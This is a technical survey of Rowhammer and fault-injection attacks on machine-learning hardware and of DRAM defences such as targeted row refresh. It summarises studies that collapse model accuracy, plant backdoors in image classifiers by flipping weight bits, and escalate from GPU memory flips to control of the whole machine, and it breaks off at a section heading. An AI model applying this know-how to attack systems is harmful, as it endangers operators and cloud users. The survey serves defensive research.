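# Hardware and system defences against Rowhammer and fault injection on machine-learning workloads

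## How a hardware fault can break a running neural network

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that multiplies and adds them. While the network runs, both are stored as bits in a computer's memory, and it runs as intended only if those bits are read back unchanged. Hardware faults can change them, either by accident or through fault injection, in which an attacker causes the fault on purpose, for example by lowering the supply voltage, speeding up the clock, or using a laser or Rowhammer.

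Rowhammer is a weakness of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the memory chips used in nearly every computer. By activating rows of a DRAM chip many times in quick succession, an ordinary program can flip bits in a nearby row that it never accessed. The attack needs no tools or physical access to the machine. Researchers have studied the effect in computers' main memory since 2014, but results on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most neural networks, came much later. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer bit flips in the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000, which is common in workstations and can also be rented from cloud companies.

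### How DRAM holds a bit

A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge on a capacitor. A transistor is the switch between the capacitor and the wire that carries the bit out. The cells form a grid, and all the cells in a row share a control wire, the wordline, which turns on their transistors together. Many rows make up a bank. *HARE* (Bostancı, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) reports 65,536 rows per bank in a common type of memory module.

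To access any memory cell, the memory controller, the circuit between processor and memory, first sends an activate command. This opens the wordline of the cell's row and copies the whole row into a strip of amplifiers called the row buffer, where reads and writes take place. Before the controller can open a different row in the same bank, it has to close the current one with a precharge command. Opening and closing a row therefore raises and lowers the voltage on its wordline, which runs right beside those of neighbouring rows.

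Charge also leaks out of the capacitors, so the controller has to restore it. It sends a refresh command once every refresh interval (tREFI), and each command recharges a fraction of the rows, so that every row is recharged once per refresh window (tREFW). For DDR5, the current generation of main memory, *From Fleet to Lab* (Taneja and Qureshi, 2026) gives an interval of 3.9 microseconds and a window of 32 milliseconds, which works out at about 8,200 refresh commands per window. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter interval, at most 1.9 microseconds, for the GDDR6 memory on graphics cards.

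### How activation disturbs the neighbours

The row that someone activates repeatedly is the aggressor row, and the nearby row whose bits flip is the victim row. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) sets out the physics. When the aggressor's wordline opens, small defects in the silicon near it trap electrons. When it closes, the defects release them, and some drift into a cell of the victim row and lower its voltage a little. After enough cycles a stored 1 reads as a 0. Cells in modern chips alternate in their position relative to the wordline, though, and in every second cell of the victim row the same aggressor pulls electrons out instead, which turns a 0 into a 1. Rowhammer therefore flips bits in both directions. (A related effect, RowPress, comes from holding a row open for a long time, and needs far fewer activations.)

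A refresh that arrives before the bit flips restores the full charge and cancels the disturbance so far. If the bit has already flipped, the refresh reads the wrong value and writes it back at full strength.

The Rowhammer threshold is the smallest number of row activations that flips a bit in a given chip. According to Taneja and Qureshi's summary of published measurements, it was about 140,000 in 2014 and 4,800 in 2020, and has stayed between 5,000 and 12,000 on DDR5 since then. The later figures count activations on each of two aggressor rows, one on either side of the victim row, so they are not strictly comparable with the first. Taneja and Qureshi calculate that an attacker can fit up to 620,000 activations of a DDR5 bank into one refresh window. That is about 25 times the 24,000 activations needed to flip a bit in a chip with a threshold of 12,000 on each row.

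Some papers put the number much lower. *RowHammer Vulnerability Counter (RVC)* (2026) gives around 500 for the latest DDR5 chips, but this figure was "speculated", not measured. The measured range is safer to use for now.

Bostancı and colleagues tested 180 DDR4 chips from four manufacturers and found that the Rowhammer threshold differs from row to row and shifts over time in the same row. They measured the weakest of 3,000 rows 2,000 times per module, and in one module the lowest value appeared only in the 1,539th round. Whoever configures a defence that has to act before the threshold is reached must therefore choose a number that may prove too high in later measurements.

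### DDR, GDDR and HBM

Three families of DRAM matter for machine learning. DDR is the main memory of servers and desktop computers. It serves the central processor (CPU) and comes on modules that plug into the board. GDDR is graphics memory, which manufacturers place around the GPU on gaming and workstation cards. HBM (high-bandwidth memory) consists of DRAM chips stacked on top of each other close to the processor. Data-centre accelerators usually use HBM because it is fast, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists parts from NVIDIA, AMD, Google and AWS that use it. *MemExplorer* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares one GDDR6 chip, which holds 2 gigabytes and delivers 64 gigabytes per second, with one stack of HBM3E, which holds 24 gigabytes and delivers about 1,000 gigabytes per second.

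The cells in DDR, GDDR and HBM work in much the same way, so all three can suffer from Rowhammer, but researchers have shown more for some than for others. Attacks on DDR go back more than a decade. For GDDR6, the GPUHammer team estimated a threshold of about 12,300 activations on their A6000, close to earlier figures for DDR4. The evidence for HBM is the least clear. Olgun and Osseiran (2023), in *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, produced flips in HBM2 chips on laboratory test boards and found large differences between chips, and even between layers of one stack. But when Lin and colleagues tried their GPUHammer attack on an NVIDIA A100, which has HBM2e, they saw no flips. They could not tell whether the chips have a higher threshold or a better built-in defence, or whether error correction inside the memory was hiding single flips. The A100 result is therefore only weak evidence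 that HBM is safe.

### What a flip does to a weight

A flipped bit on a machine running a neural network can corrupt the weights, the code, or the page tables that keep programs' memory separate. Weights are the largest target, and the harm depends heavily on which bit of a weight flips.

Many models store weights in FP16, a 16-bit floating-point format with one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. For ordinary values, with sign *s*, exponent *e* and fraction *m*, the number is

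(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e*−15) × (1 + *m*/1024).

The weight 0.5 has *e* = 14, or 01110 in binary. The top exponent bit counts for 16, so flipping it gives *e* = 30, and the weight becomes 2^15. Other models use INT8, eight-bit whole numbers that the software multiplies by a scale factor. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for this format, in which the top bit counts as −128.

| Format | Before the flip | After the flip | Change |
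|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0 01110 0000000000 = 0.5 | 0 11110 0000000000 = 32,768 | a factor of 2^16 (65,536) |
| INT8 | 00000011 = 3 | 10000011 = −125 | 128 steps down |

Trained weights are mostly small, and every FP16 number of magnitude below 2 has a 0 in the top exponent bit. Flipping that bit to 1 makes nearly any weight enormous. Multiplying an input by that weight then gives a product that swamps the other terms in the sum. The largest finite FP16 number is 65,504, so even an input of 2 can push the product out of range.

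In the GPUHammer experiment, Lin and colleagues did this on real hardware. They had found eight bits they could flip on the A6000, although its memory appears to have a built-in defence that refreshes the neighbours of heavily accessed rows. Error-correcting memory was off. They attacked five image classifiers with FP16 weights: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. For each model and each of four flippable bits, they made 50 attempts, each flipping one bit in a different weight, and reported the worst result.

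A flip in the top exponent bit cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%. The five models started between 57% and 80% and all ended at or below about 0.1%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among 1,000 categories. These figures are the worst of 50 attempts, which overstates the attack's effect only slightly, since eight attempts were enough on average to destroy over 99% of the models' original accuracy. Two of the four bits were in the fraction part of the number, and flipping them changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Models in FP32, the 32-bit format, also suffered little harm, because none of the eight flips in that test hit the top exponent bit.

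INT8 limits the damage from a flipped weight, since no flip can move a weight by more than 128 steps. But *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) points out that INT8 models keep a few small sets of numbers in a wider format, such as the biases that a layer adds to its outputs. In six image and audio networks, one random flip in a typical set of biases disturbed the output 65 to 12,000 times as much as one in a typical set of INT8 weights. For the classifier ResNet18, the median accuracy loss was 75 percentage points for biases and zero for INT8 weights. Language models have similar weak spots, and on a real computer with up-to-date software, the attack reduced the scores of four small ones on a multiple-choice test to 25% in the median run, which is what always choosing the most common answer would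 score.

An attacker can also use hardware faults to plant a backdoor, which is harder to notice than a collapse in accuracy. A backdoored model answers normally until its input contains a trigger pattern, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Roy and colleagues used Rowhammer to plant such backdoors in two small image classifiers on three DDR4 chips. The trigger worked close to 90% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 83%.

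### What a flip does to code and page tables

Faults can also corrupt the code that runs a model, since it is stored in memory too. Much of the arithmetic on an NVIDIA GPU uses cuBLAS, the company's library for matrix operations. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) changed a single branch instruction in the copy of cuBLAS in GPU memory, which reduced the accuracy of models from up to 80% to 0%. The weights were still correct, so checking them would not have revealed the change. They reached the code by first taking over a page table, but other attacks flip bits in code directly. According to Abumandour and colleagues, these direct attacks need no knowledge of the weights, but they require one exact bit to flip, which is harder to arrange than a flip anywhere in a large array.

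Page tables are a smaller target, but corrupting them has much worse consequences. A program uses its own memory addresses, which the page table maps to physical memory one block (a "page") at a time. The table also controls what the program may access. Each entry holds the number of a physical page and a few permission bits, such as one that makes the page read-only. On NVIDIA GPUs, every process has its own page tables, stored in the GPU's own memory, in the same kind of DRAM as the weights.

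If a bit flips in the page number of a page-table entry, the program's address leads to someone else's page. This usually causes a crash or stray corruption. It is more dangerous when the entry now leads to a page table, because the program can then rewrite its own address mappings and access anything in GPU memory. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues used this access to read secret keys from another process's encryption software, copy the weights of a language model, and make the change to cuBLAS.

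The GPUBreach attack began with flipped bits in graphics memory and ended with full administrator control of the computer, which is far more serious than a loss of accuracy in one model. A GPU can read and write parts of the computer's main memory directly, and a unit called the IOMMU limits which parts it can reach. GPUBreach worked even with the IOMMU on. The GPU has to share some memory with its driver, the software on the CPU that controls it, and the driver trusted the data there. Corrupting that data made the driver itself write where it should not, which led to control of the machine.

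### Who the attacker may be

One possible attacker is another user of the same GPU. Cloud operators can let several customers take turns on one card, each for a fraction of a second, while everyone's data stays in memory between turns. GPUHammer assumes this arrangement. The attack works only if both customers have data in the same memory bank, so a customer who rents the whole card is not exposed to this attack from another customer.

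An attacker can also run an unprivileged process on the victim's machine, even if no other customer shares it. The process might be a program in an ordinary user account or malware that has got into one, and the attacker's goal is often to gain control of the system. GPUBreach considers this kind of attack, and the later *GPUThor*, by Lin and colleagues, covers both this and attacks by another customer on the same machine. Such a process can also attack models that run on the CPU, whose weights are stored in DDR memory. It is usually sensible to assume that the attacker knows the defence well. Taneja and Qureshi, for instance, assume that the attacker knows every detail of the algorithm and its settings, but not the random numbers it draws.

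An attacker with physical access has more options, including lasers and tampering with the voltage or clock. These can cause faults in the processor's logic and memory, which a defence inside the DRAM cannot prevent. A laser attack requires special equipment and an opened chip, as Roy and colleagues note when explaining why they prefer Rowhammer. Cameras and car computers that an attacker can physically reach are more plausible targets for these attacks than a server in a locked room.

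*Loaded Dice* (2026) cites observations of Rowhammer bit flips under ordinary workloads, with no attacker involved. Rowhammer is therefore also a reliability problem, and operators have reason to care about it even if they trust all their users.

### Four jobs for a defence

A defence can prevent the flip, correct it, detect it, or contain the damage.

A defence has to act before an aggressor row reaches the threshold. *An Empirical Framework for Quantifying DRAM Read-Disturbance-Induced System Failure Probability (QRD)* (2026) lists the main ways to do this: refresh the victim rows early, slow down accesses to the aggressor, or keep possible aggressors and victims physically apart. The first two depend on knowing which rows are busy and how much activity is too much. That limit is hard to know because the thresholds shift.

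Error-correcting code (ECC) stores redundant bits next to the data and uses them to repair flipped bits when the data is read. The usual form, SECDED, can correct one wrong bit or detect two in each code word, which is a small block of data with its redundant bits. Three or more wrong bits can pass as valid data or lead to a wrong repair, and the program then continues with false values. The strength of ECC therefore depends on how many bits an attacker can flip in one code word.

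To detect a fault, a system only needs to establish that something changed. It can use a checksum over the weights or a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag, computed with a secret key, that an attacker cannot forge for altered data. The system can then reload a clean copy or stop. Stopping prevents the attacker from getting wrong answers out of the model, but the attacker can still take it out of service.

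Containment limits which data a successful bit flip can affect. If each customer's data lie in a separate part of the memory, an attacker's hammering mostly damages the attacker's own data. The IOMMU also provides containment by limiting where a device can write, but GPUBreach shows that this doesn't make what the device writes safe for the driver to trust.

Early refresh and ECC work on bits regardless of what they represent, so they help protect the weights, the code and the page tables. A checksum over the weights covers only the weights. It would have caught the single flip that ruined ResNet50, but missed the altered branch in cuBLAS and the page-table entry that made that change possible.

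## Targeted row refresh: what it is and how it works

Targeted row refresh (TRR) finds rows that a program is activating heavily and gives their neighbours an extra refresh before any bits flip.

Targeted row refresh (TRR) is a name for several mechanisms that work in different places. *TRRespass* (Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues, 2020) identified them by examining Intel processors and DDR4 modules. Memory standards let a module report how many activations its rows can take, so that the memory controller can refresh neighbouring rows in time. Intel built a version called pseudo-TRR (pTRR) into the memory controllers of some server processors. DRAM makers put their own undisclosed versions inside the chips, and most current machines depend on these.

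### Refreshing everything more often

Computer makers first responded to Rowhammer with firmware that doubled the refresh rate of the whole memory. This halves the time an attacker has to reach the Rowhammer threshold, but that is still long enough. A DDR4 chip normally refreshes each row every 64 milliseconds. Frigo and colleagues put the shortest time between two activations in the same bank at about 45 nanoseconds, which allows 1.4 million activations per refresh window. Doubling the refresh rate still allows about 700,000. With refresh switched off, which also disables targeted row refresh, one of their DDR4 modules showed bit flips after 50,000 activations.

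To keep an attacker below 50,000 activations by faster refresh alone, the controller would have to refresh every row about 28 times as often, with a refresh command every 0.28 microseconds instead of every 7.8. Refreshing uses energy, and the memory cannot deliver data while it refreshes. In *Techniques for probabilistic dynamic random access memory row repair*, a patent that Intel filed in 2013, Crawford, Morris and colleagues (2016) accept that faster refresh needs little change to the controller but object that it greatly slows the memory and increases power use. Targeted refresh gives extra refreshes to only a few rows.

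### The maximum activate count and TRR mode

A controller that refreshes victim rows itself needs to know how many activations the DRAM can take. Every memory module has a small read-only chip, called the SPD (serial presence detect), that stores the module's settings and is read by the processor at startup. According to Frigo and colleagues, modules that also list a maximum activate count there have been available since about 2014. JEDEC, the industry body that writes the DRAM standards, allows three kinds of entry: a number, such as 300,000; "untested"; or "unlimited", which means the manufacturer claims the module is free of Rowhammer.

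Most of the 42 DDR4 modules in the *TRRespass* study listed "unlimited". A controller that relies on this entry adds no protection of its own, so protection depends entirely on the DRAM chips. Even a specific number is only the manufacturer's estimate, and Bostancı and colleagues' measurements of shifting thresholds show how hard it is to find the true minimum.

To trigger a refresh in TRR mode, the controller sends a command identifying the aggressor row, and the DRAM determines which rows lie next to it. This division is sensible because the controller can monitor every activation, while the chip's maker knows how the rows are laid out. *Techniques for determining victim row addresses in a volatile memory* (Mandava, Morris and colleagues, 2016), another Intel patent from 2013, describes such a command as a possible addition to future DRAMs, since modules in use at the time could not calculate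 the victims' addresses. Frigo and colleagues later found no targeted refresh by the controller on any of the four DDR4 systems they tested, which suggests that few machines ever used it.

### Intel's pseudo-TRR

Intel's pTRR runs entirely in the memory controller and works with ordinary DRAM. In Crawford and colleagues' design, each time the controller activates a row, there is a 1-in-*P* chance that it also refreshes the rows on either side. A circuit generates pseudo-random numbers, and a match with a preset value triggers the extra refresh. The controller keeps no table of busy rows, but the more often a program activates a row, the more refreshes its neighbours receive.

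If a bit flips after *T* activations, the chance that none of them triggers a refresh is

(1 − 1/*P*)^*T*.

The patent gives these values:

| Activations before a flip (*T*) | *P* = 4,096 | *P* = 2,048 | *P* = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 3 × 10^−27 | 9 × 10^−54 | 8 × 10^−107 |
| 125,000 | 6 × 10^−14 | 3 × 10^−27 | 9 × 10^−54 |
| 25,000 | 0.002 | 5 × 10^−6 | 2 × 10^−11 |

A busy server gives even an event with a probability of 6 × 10^−14 many chances to occur. Crawford and colleagues consider a machine with eight DDR3 modules that performs 84.8 million activations every 64 milliseconds, and treat each activation as the possible start of a sequence that escapes. Their target is fewer than one such escape in a billion hours. A *P* of 4,096 meets this target if the chip can withstand 250,000 activations, but a chip that can withstand only 125,000 needs a *P* of 2,048. If the chip can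 withstand only 25,000, even a *P* of 1,024 would allow over 100 escapes an hour in the worst case.

Modern chips are close to that last row of the table. A DDR5 chip with a threshold of 12,000 on each of two aggressors flips a bit after a total of 24,000 activations. Crawford and colleagues' formula gives a *P* of about 500 for such a chip, which means eight times as many extra refreshes as a *P* of 4,096. Since each trigger refreshes two to four rows, this would still add less than 1% to the number of activations. In theory, the random method could therefore protect chips with today's thresholds, provided an attacker cannot predict the random numbers.

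The controller refreshes a victim row by activating it, which restores its charge. It also has to find the right rows, and rows with consecutive addresses are not always neighbours on the chip. Some modules swap address bits on one side of the board, some invert them, and some manufacturers use their own mapping. Mandava and colleagues' controller therefore translates the aggressor's address into its physical position, adds and subtracts one to find the neighbours, and translates the results back into addresses. If it has the wrong mapping, it refreshes the wrong rows and leaves the victims exposed.

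The patents show how Intel's engineers designed pTRR, but not necessarily what the company shipped. Citing Intel's public documentation, Frigo and colleagues describe a different trigger, in which the controller refreshes the victims once activations exceed the declared maximum. They tested a machine with a 2013 Xeon server processor and saw far fewer bit flips with the declared maximum set to 400,000 than with it set to "unlimited", but either design could produce that result.

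Few processors seem to have pTRR. Frigo and colleagues tested seven Intel processors from 2013 to 2018, and only the Xeon E5-2620 v2 used it. That processor fell back to doubling the refresh rate when the module's entry was "untested". A 2016 Xeon also doubled the refresh rate, and the other five, including all four desktop processors, showed no defence in the controller. In the Intel forum thread *About Intel CPU new feature p-trr(Pseudo Taret Row Refresh)*, an Intel employee said that another server processor, the Xeon E5-2428L, did not support pTRR. These tests do not cover newer servers, but Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* also reports that only some processors have their own TRR.

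### TRR inside the DRAM chip

Targeted row refresh inside a DRAM chip works without the memory controller. The chip tracks its own activations and refreshes the victim rows, and its manufacturer knows which rows are neighbours. Frigo and colleagues suggest that manufacturers have used this method widely since about 2016, the date of the oldest module in their set that listed its maximum activation count as "unlimited".

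| Version | Tracks or selects aggressors | Refreshes victims | Row layout the controller must know | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRR mode | Memory controller | DRAM, on command | None | Little sign of use |
| Intel pTRR | Memory controller | Memory controller | The module's full address mapping | A few Xeon servers, with DDR3 in the one confirmed case |
| In-DRAM TRR | DRAM | DRAM | None | DDR4, DDR5 and apparently GDDR6 |

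Manufacturers do not publish how their versions of targeted row refresh work, and Google notes that the details differ between makers and even between models. Ordinary software cannot observe the extra refreshes, because they happen inside the chip and cause no visible delay. Researchers therefore have to infer the design from which bits flip. Frigo and colleagues replaced the memory controller with SoftMC, a programmable controller that gives exact control over every command sent to the DRAM. *Uncovering In-DRAM RowHammer Protection Mechanisms* (2021) extends this approach with a tool that can issue refresh commands at any moment, and applies it to modules from the three major manufacturers.

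### One cycle of protection

Frigo and colleagues divide in-DRAM TRR into a sampler, which finds aggressors, and an inhibitor, which refreshes their victims.

The sampler monitors the activate commands that reach a bank. Some designs count activations of particular rows, while others sample commands only at certain moments between two refresh commands. In one of the two modules that Frigo and colleagues studied closely, whether the sampler detected a row seemed to depend on the order of commands and the row's address. They suspect that the designers saved storage space in a way that made some addresses conflict.

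The chip then writes the suspected aggressors into a small table called the tracker. *Loaded Dice* gives a typical size of 4 to 28 entries per bank, and Frigo and colleagues inferred 4 entries in one of their modules and 6 in the other. A bank can have 65,536 rows, so nearly all rows are outside the table at any moment. Some chips pick rows at random instead of keeping counts.

Next, the chip chooses an aggressor, for example the one with the highest count, and waits for an ordinary refresh command before refreshing its neighbours. After each command, the controller does not access the memory for a fixed time, called tRFC, while the chip recharges the rows that are due. TRR uses part of this time to refresh the victim rows. Only a few extra rows fit, because the chip cannot extend tRFC and the controller may access the memory again as soon as it ends.

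According to *Loaded Dice*, many designs cover victims up to two rows away on either side of an aggressor, which can mean four rows per aggressor. Frigo and colleagues concluded that the module with the four-entry tracker refreshed only one victim row per refresh command, and probably removed the aggressor from its table afterwards. The aggressor's other neighbour could then remain unprotected unless the same aggressor was sampled again.

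The mechanism works when there are few aggressor rows. In one test on this module, hammering two rows without refresh commands between rounds caused 2,866 bit flips. A single refresh command after each round reduced that to one flip, and two commands eliminated the flips. Regular refresh reaches only a small fraction of the rows with each command, too few to explain this drop, so the chip must have been adding protective refreshes at every command.

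DDR5 chips use more elaborate versions of the cycle. *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) found that these versions have far fewer blind spots than the ones in DDR4, and that the remaining blind spots are spread over many refresh intervals. The chips in the study achieved this without refresh management (RFM), a command that lets the controller give the DRAM extra time for protection.

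### How many chances a GDDR6 chip gets

The number of protective refreshes in a refresh window limits what any tracker can do. For the GDDR6 memory on NVIDIA graphics cards, Lin and colleagues give figures in *GPUThor* that allow a rough calculation. The window is 32 milliseconds and the refresh interval is at most 1.9 microseconds, so the controller sends about

32,000 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 16,800

refresh commands per window. If each one included a protective refresh, the chip would have 16,800 chances to restore a victim row. But Lin and colleagues infer that GDDR6 chips do this only about once in 72 intervals, which leaves

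16,800 ÷ 72 ≈ 234

chances per window, or one every 137 microseconds. The DDR4 modules that Frigo and colleagues examined had one every 7.8 microseconds.

Lin and colleagues estimated the figure of 72 from the conditions under which they could reproduce a known bit flip. Neither NVIDIA nor the memory makers document it. Earlier work on the same kind of GPU had assumed a protective refresh in every interval.

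Even 234 chances are enough to stop a single busy row from flipping bits in its neighbours. In Lin and colleagues' tests, a GPU program activated rows in one bank about 24 times per interval, or roughly 1,700 times between two protective refreshes. The lowest number of activations they found could flip a bit was about 12,300. Even if one row received every activation, seven protective refreshes would pass before it could flip a bit, and the chip would need to choose that row at only one of them. TRR is much less effective when the activations are spread over many rows, because it may use its few chances on the wrong ones.

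### What a small tracker can guarantee

At 24 activations per interval, a GDDR6 bank receives about 403,000 activations in one window, so at most 32 rows can each reach the 12,300 at which they pose a danger. A tracker that counts activations therefore needs 32 entries to be able, in principle, to hold every such row. Lin and colleagues take the actual tracker to have 16, so it cannot hold all 32 at once.

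The gap can be wider on DDR5, where up to 620,000 activations fit into a window and the lowest measured threshold is about 5,000 activations per aggressor. As many as 124 rows could reach that threshold, while typical trackers have 28 entries or fewer. With so few entries, no counting method can guarantee that it tracks every such row, because the tracker has to drop rows to make room for others and loses their counts. Per-row activation counting (PRAC) avoids this by giving every row its own counter.

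Random selection instead offers a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose a chip selects each activation with a chance of 1 in 24, or about one row per interval. If a single row receives all 24 activations in an interval, the chip still has a (23/24)^24, or 36%, chance of missing it. *MINT* (2024) points out this weakness of simple sampling. But a bit flips only if the misses continue, and the chance of missing the row in ten consecutive intervals is below 1 in 20,000.

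*MINT* proposes a better-designed tracker with only one entry per bank, which stores the row whose neighbours the chip will refresh next. It can protect chips with thresholds down to 2,800 activations on one aggressor row, or 1,400 on each of two. A counting tracker called Mithril needs 677 entries for similar protection, and an ideal tracker with a counter for every row would improve on *MINT* by less than a factor of two. Measured DDR5 thresholds are between 5,000 and 12,000, so even a small tracker may be able to protect these chips.

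These figures assume the chip can handle one aggressor at every refresh command. If it does so only once in 72 intervals, as seems to happen on GDDR6, the same tracker protects far less. Controllers may also postpone refresh commands, so *MINT* adds a small queue to keep track of selected rows until the next one arrives. Outsiders can check such a guarantee for a published design, but not for the secret designs in commercial chips, and researchers have flipped bits on DDR4, DDR5 and GDDR6 despite TRR.

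### Weights, code and page tables alike

TRR uses row addresses and activations, not row contents, so it protects weights, code and page tables equally. It doesn't require changing or retraining the model, or specifying where its weights are in memory.

TRR cannot give extra protection to the most important bits, such as the top exponent bits of the weights. It also gives the operator no warning when it misses an aggressor row, so the model keeps using any weight with a flipped bit until the software reloads the weights or another defence finds the error.

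## How well targeted row refresh has held up in tests

Researchers have flipped bits on DDR4, DDR5 and GDDR6 memory with targeted row refresh active. An early attack in 2020 worked on about a third of the DDR4 modules tested. By 2026, researchers could flip hundreds of thousands of bits per gigabyte on one graphics card. The Rowhammer threshold hardly changed over those years, so attackers probably improved mostly by learning how the hidden defences work.

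### Small trackers on DDR4

Manufacturers claimed that TRR had solved the Rowhammer problem on DDR4. Frigo and colleagues tested this claim in *TRRespass*. They did not know how most of the trackers worked, so they wrote a program that tried many combinations of rows and checked for flips. The program found flips on 13 of the 42 modules they tested.

The main weakness was the small tracker, which seemed to hold only a few rows in the two modules that Frigo and colleagues studied closely. When more rows than that were being activated frequently, the tracker missed some aggressors.

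The other 29 modules showed no flips. They may have had better trackers or higher thresholds, or the program may not have tried the right combination. Later attacks on DDR4 make the last explanation likely for many of them.

### Studying a defence that nobody has documented

*Uncovering In-DRAM RowHammer Protection Mechanisms* (2021) introduced a way to observe TRR directly. A DRAM cell loses its charge if nothing refreshes it, and the time this takes can be measured for each row. The researchers stopped the ordinary refresh, activated some rows, and waited until a nearby row should have lost its data. If the data were still correct, the chip must have refreshed that row itself. By repeating this test, they worked out which rows a chip tracks, when it acts and which neighbours it refreshes.

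Researchers used knowledge of how targeted row refresh (TRR) works to bypass it on all 45 DDR4 modules they tested, which came from the three major manufacturers. On the most vulnerable modules, up to 99.9% of rows had at least one bit flip.

The method requires a programmable memory controller, which an ordinary attacker does not have. But once someone has analysed a design, the results apply to other modules that use it, and the manufacturer cannot change the circuit in chips it has already sold. Keeping a design secret therefore gives only temporary protection, and published designs such as *MINT* do not rely on secrecy.

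In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues note that there is no open test equipment for GDDR6, a type of GPU memory. They and later teams had to run ordinary GPU programs and infer how targeted row refresh (TRR) behaves from the resulting bit flips, so their conclusions about TRR on GPUs are less certain than those about DDR4.

### Predictable schedules on DDR4 and DDR5

A larger tracker helps only if the chip detects the aggressors. Many DDR4 chips sample activations only at certain moments, which recur on a regular schedule. *Blacksmith* (Jattke, van der Veen and colleagues, 2022) exploited this regularity to flip bits on all 40 DDR4 modules tested. *GPUThor* (Lin and colleagues) gives the highest rate as 550,000 flips per gigabyte, or roughly one bit in 16,000.

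DDR5 held up better at first. A 2024 attack flipped bits on some DDR5 modules, but most seemed safe. In *Phoenix*, Meyer, Jattke and colleagues later examined modules from SK Hynix, one of the three major manufacturers. Earlier attacks could not stay aligned with the long TRR schedule in these modules. But the schedule repeats, and the chips sample some refresh intervals much less than others. Meyer and colleagues used these lightly sampled intervals to flip bits on all 15 modules they tested, despite the error correction built into DDR5 chips.

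Tripling the refresh rate stopped the bit flips on the test machines. This is a practical stopgap, but it reduces performance and leaves the weakness in place. The study covered only one manufacturer, so it doesn't show how well DDR5 from Samsung or Micron would resist a similar attack.

### From eight flips to hundreds of thousands on GPUs

In the GPUHammer study, Lin and colleagues tested four memory banks on an RTX A6000 and found only eight bit flips, with at least one in each bank. No flips appeared until more than 16 rows were hammered at once, which suggests that the tracker has 16 entries. Frigo and colleagues had found the same weakness in DDR4, where the tracker was somewhat smaller.

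Three more teams reported GPU attacks in 2026. Lin and colleagues used an A6000 again for *GPUBreach*. In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues also attacked the GeForce RTX 3060, a common desktop card, and found over 1,100 flips on it. In *GDDRHammer*, the broadest of these studies, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards and flipped bits on 16 of 17 RTX A6000s.

GPUThor followed later that year and found far more flips. Lin and colleagues tested four models from Ampere, the NVIDIA generation that includes the A6000, and spent 24 hours on each of four banks per card. Their comparison with the earlier attacks, all with ECC off, gives these figures:

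| Attack | Card | Flips per bank | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 2.0 | 16 |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 2.2 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 5.6 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 94.8 | 758 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 14,311 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 23,597 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 4,689 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 4,548 | 72,768 |

Lin and colleagues say that GPUThor produces up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as GPUHammer. This ratio compares GPUThor on an A5000 with GPUHammer on the A6000 from the 2025 study, so it reflects differences between the cards as well as the attacks. In a fairer test, Lin and colleagues ran both attacks on the same cards. GPUThor produced 2,602 times as many flips as GPUHammer on the A6000, but only 143 times as many on the A5000, where GPUHammer produced 658 flips.

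Part of the improvement had little to do with TRR. GPUs combine some repeated memory requests to save bandwidth, so a program may cause fewer activations than its author expects. Lin and colleagues believe this limited GeForge in particular. The low counts in the early studies therefore reflected this behaviour as well as the strength of the defence.

Higher flip rates give an attacker many more neural network weights to choose from. Each 16-bit FP16 weight has one top exponent bit, and flipping it can ruin a model. If vulnerable cells are equally common at every bit position, an attacker could expect to find one in that position per gigabyte of weights at GPUHammer's rate of 16 flips per gigabyte, and about 23,600 at GPUThor's rate on the A5000. Probably fewer than half of those 23,600 cells are useful, because over half of the flips were from 1 to 0, in tests where the victim row held only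 ones. The top exponent bit of a typical weight is already 0.

The Rowhammer threshold was a poor predictor of how many bits would flip. Of Lin and colleagues' four cards, the A5000 had the highest minimum threshold, 15,800 activations, but also the most flips. The minimum describes only the weakest cell found, and a card can have very few cells that weak but many that are only slightly stronger.

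### Why GDDRHammer has two flip counts

Hu and colleagues report an average of 129 flips per bank in their abstract, and Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* repeats that number. The table in *GPUThor* lists 94.8 for the same attack. Hu and colleagues measured both figures, but in different tests.

The lower figure comes from a single A6000. Hu and colleagues tested all the rows in four banks and found 379 flips, an average of 94.75 per bank. When they ran the GPUHammer code on the same card, they found 11.

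The higher figure appears to come from the 16 cards that showed flips. These averaged 1,032 flips per gigabyte, and an A6000 has eight banks per gigabyte:

1,032 ÷ 8 = 129.

Hu and colleagues do not show this calculation, but it matches their number exactly. The average leaves out the A6000 that showed no flips. Including it would lower the result to about 121.

The test on 16 cards covered many more devices but much less memory on each. The six-hour runs averaged 4.65 flips per hour, or about 28 flips per card. At 1,032 flips per gigabyte, that is roughly 27 megabytes of tested memory, while a single bank holds 128 megabytes. The figure of 129 flips per bank is therefore projected from a small sample of each card's memory. The lower figure is a better match for GPUThor, which also tested whole banks, but it describes only one card.

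Differences between cards are larger than the gap between these two figures. The 16 A6000s ranged from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte under the same test. GPUThor's A6000 result comes from one card, so an unusually vulnerable card could explain some of its advantage. But its 114,488 flips per gigabyte are 28 times the rate on the most vulnerable of Hu and colleagues' cards, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance.

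### A protective refresh every 72 intervals

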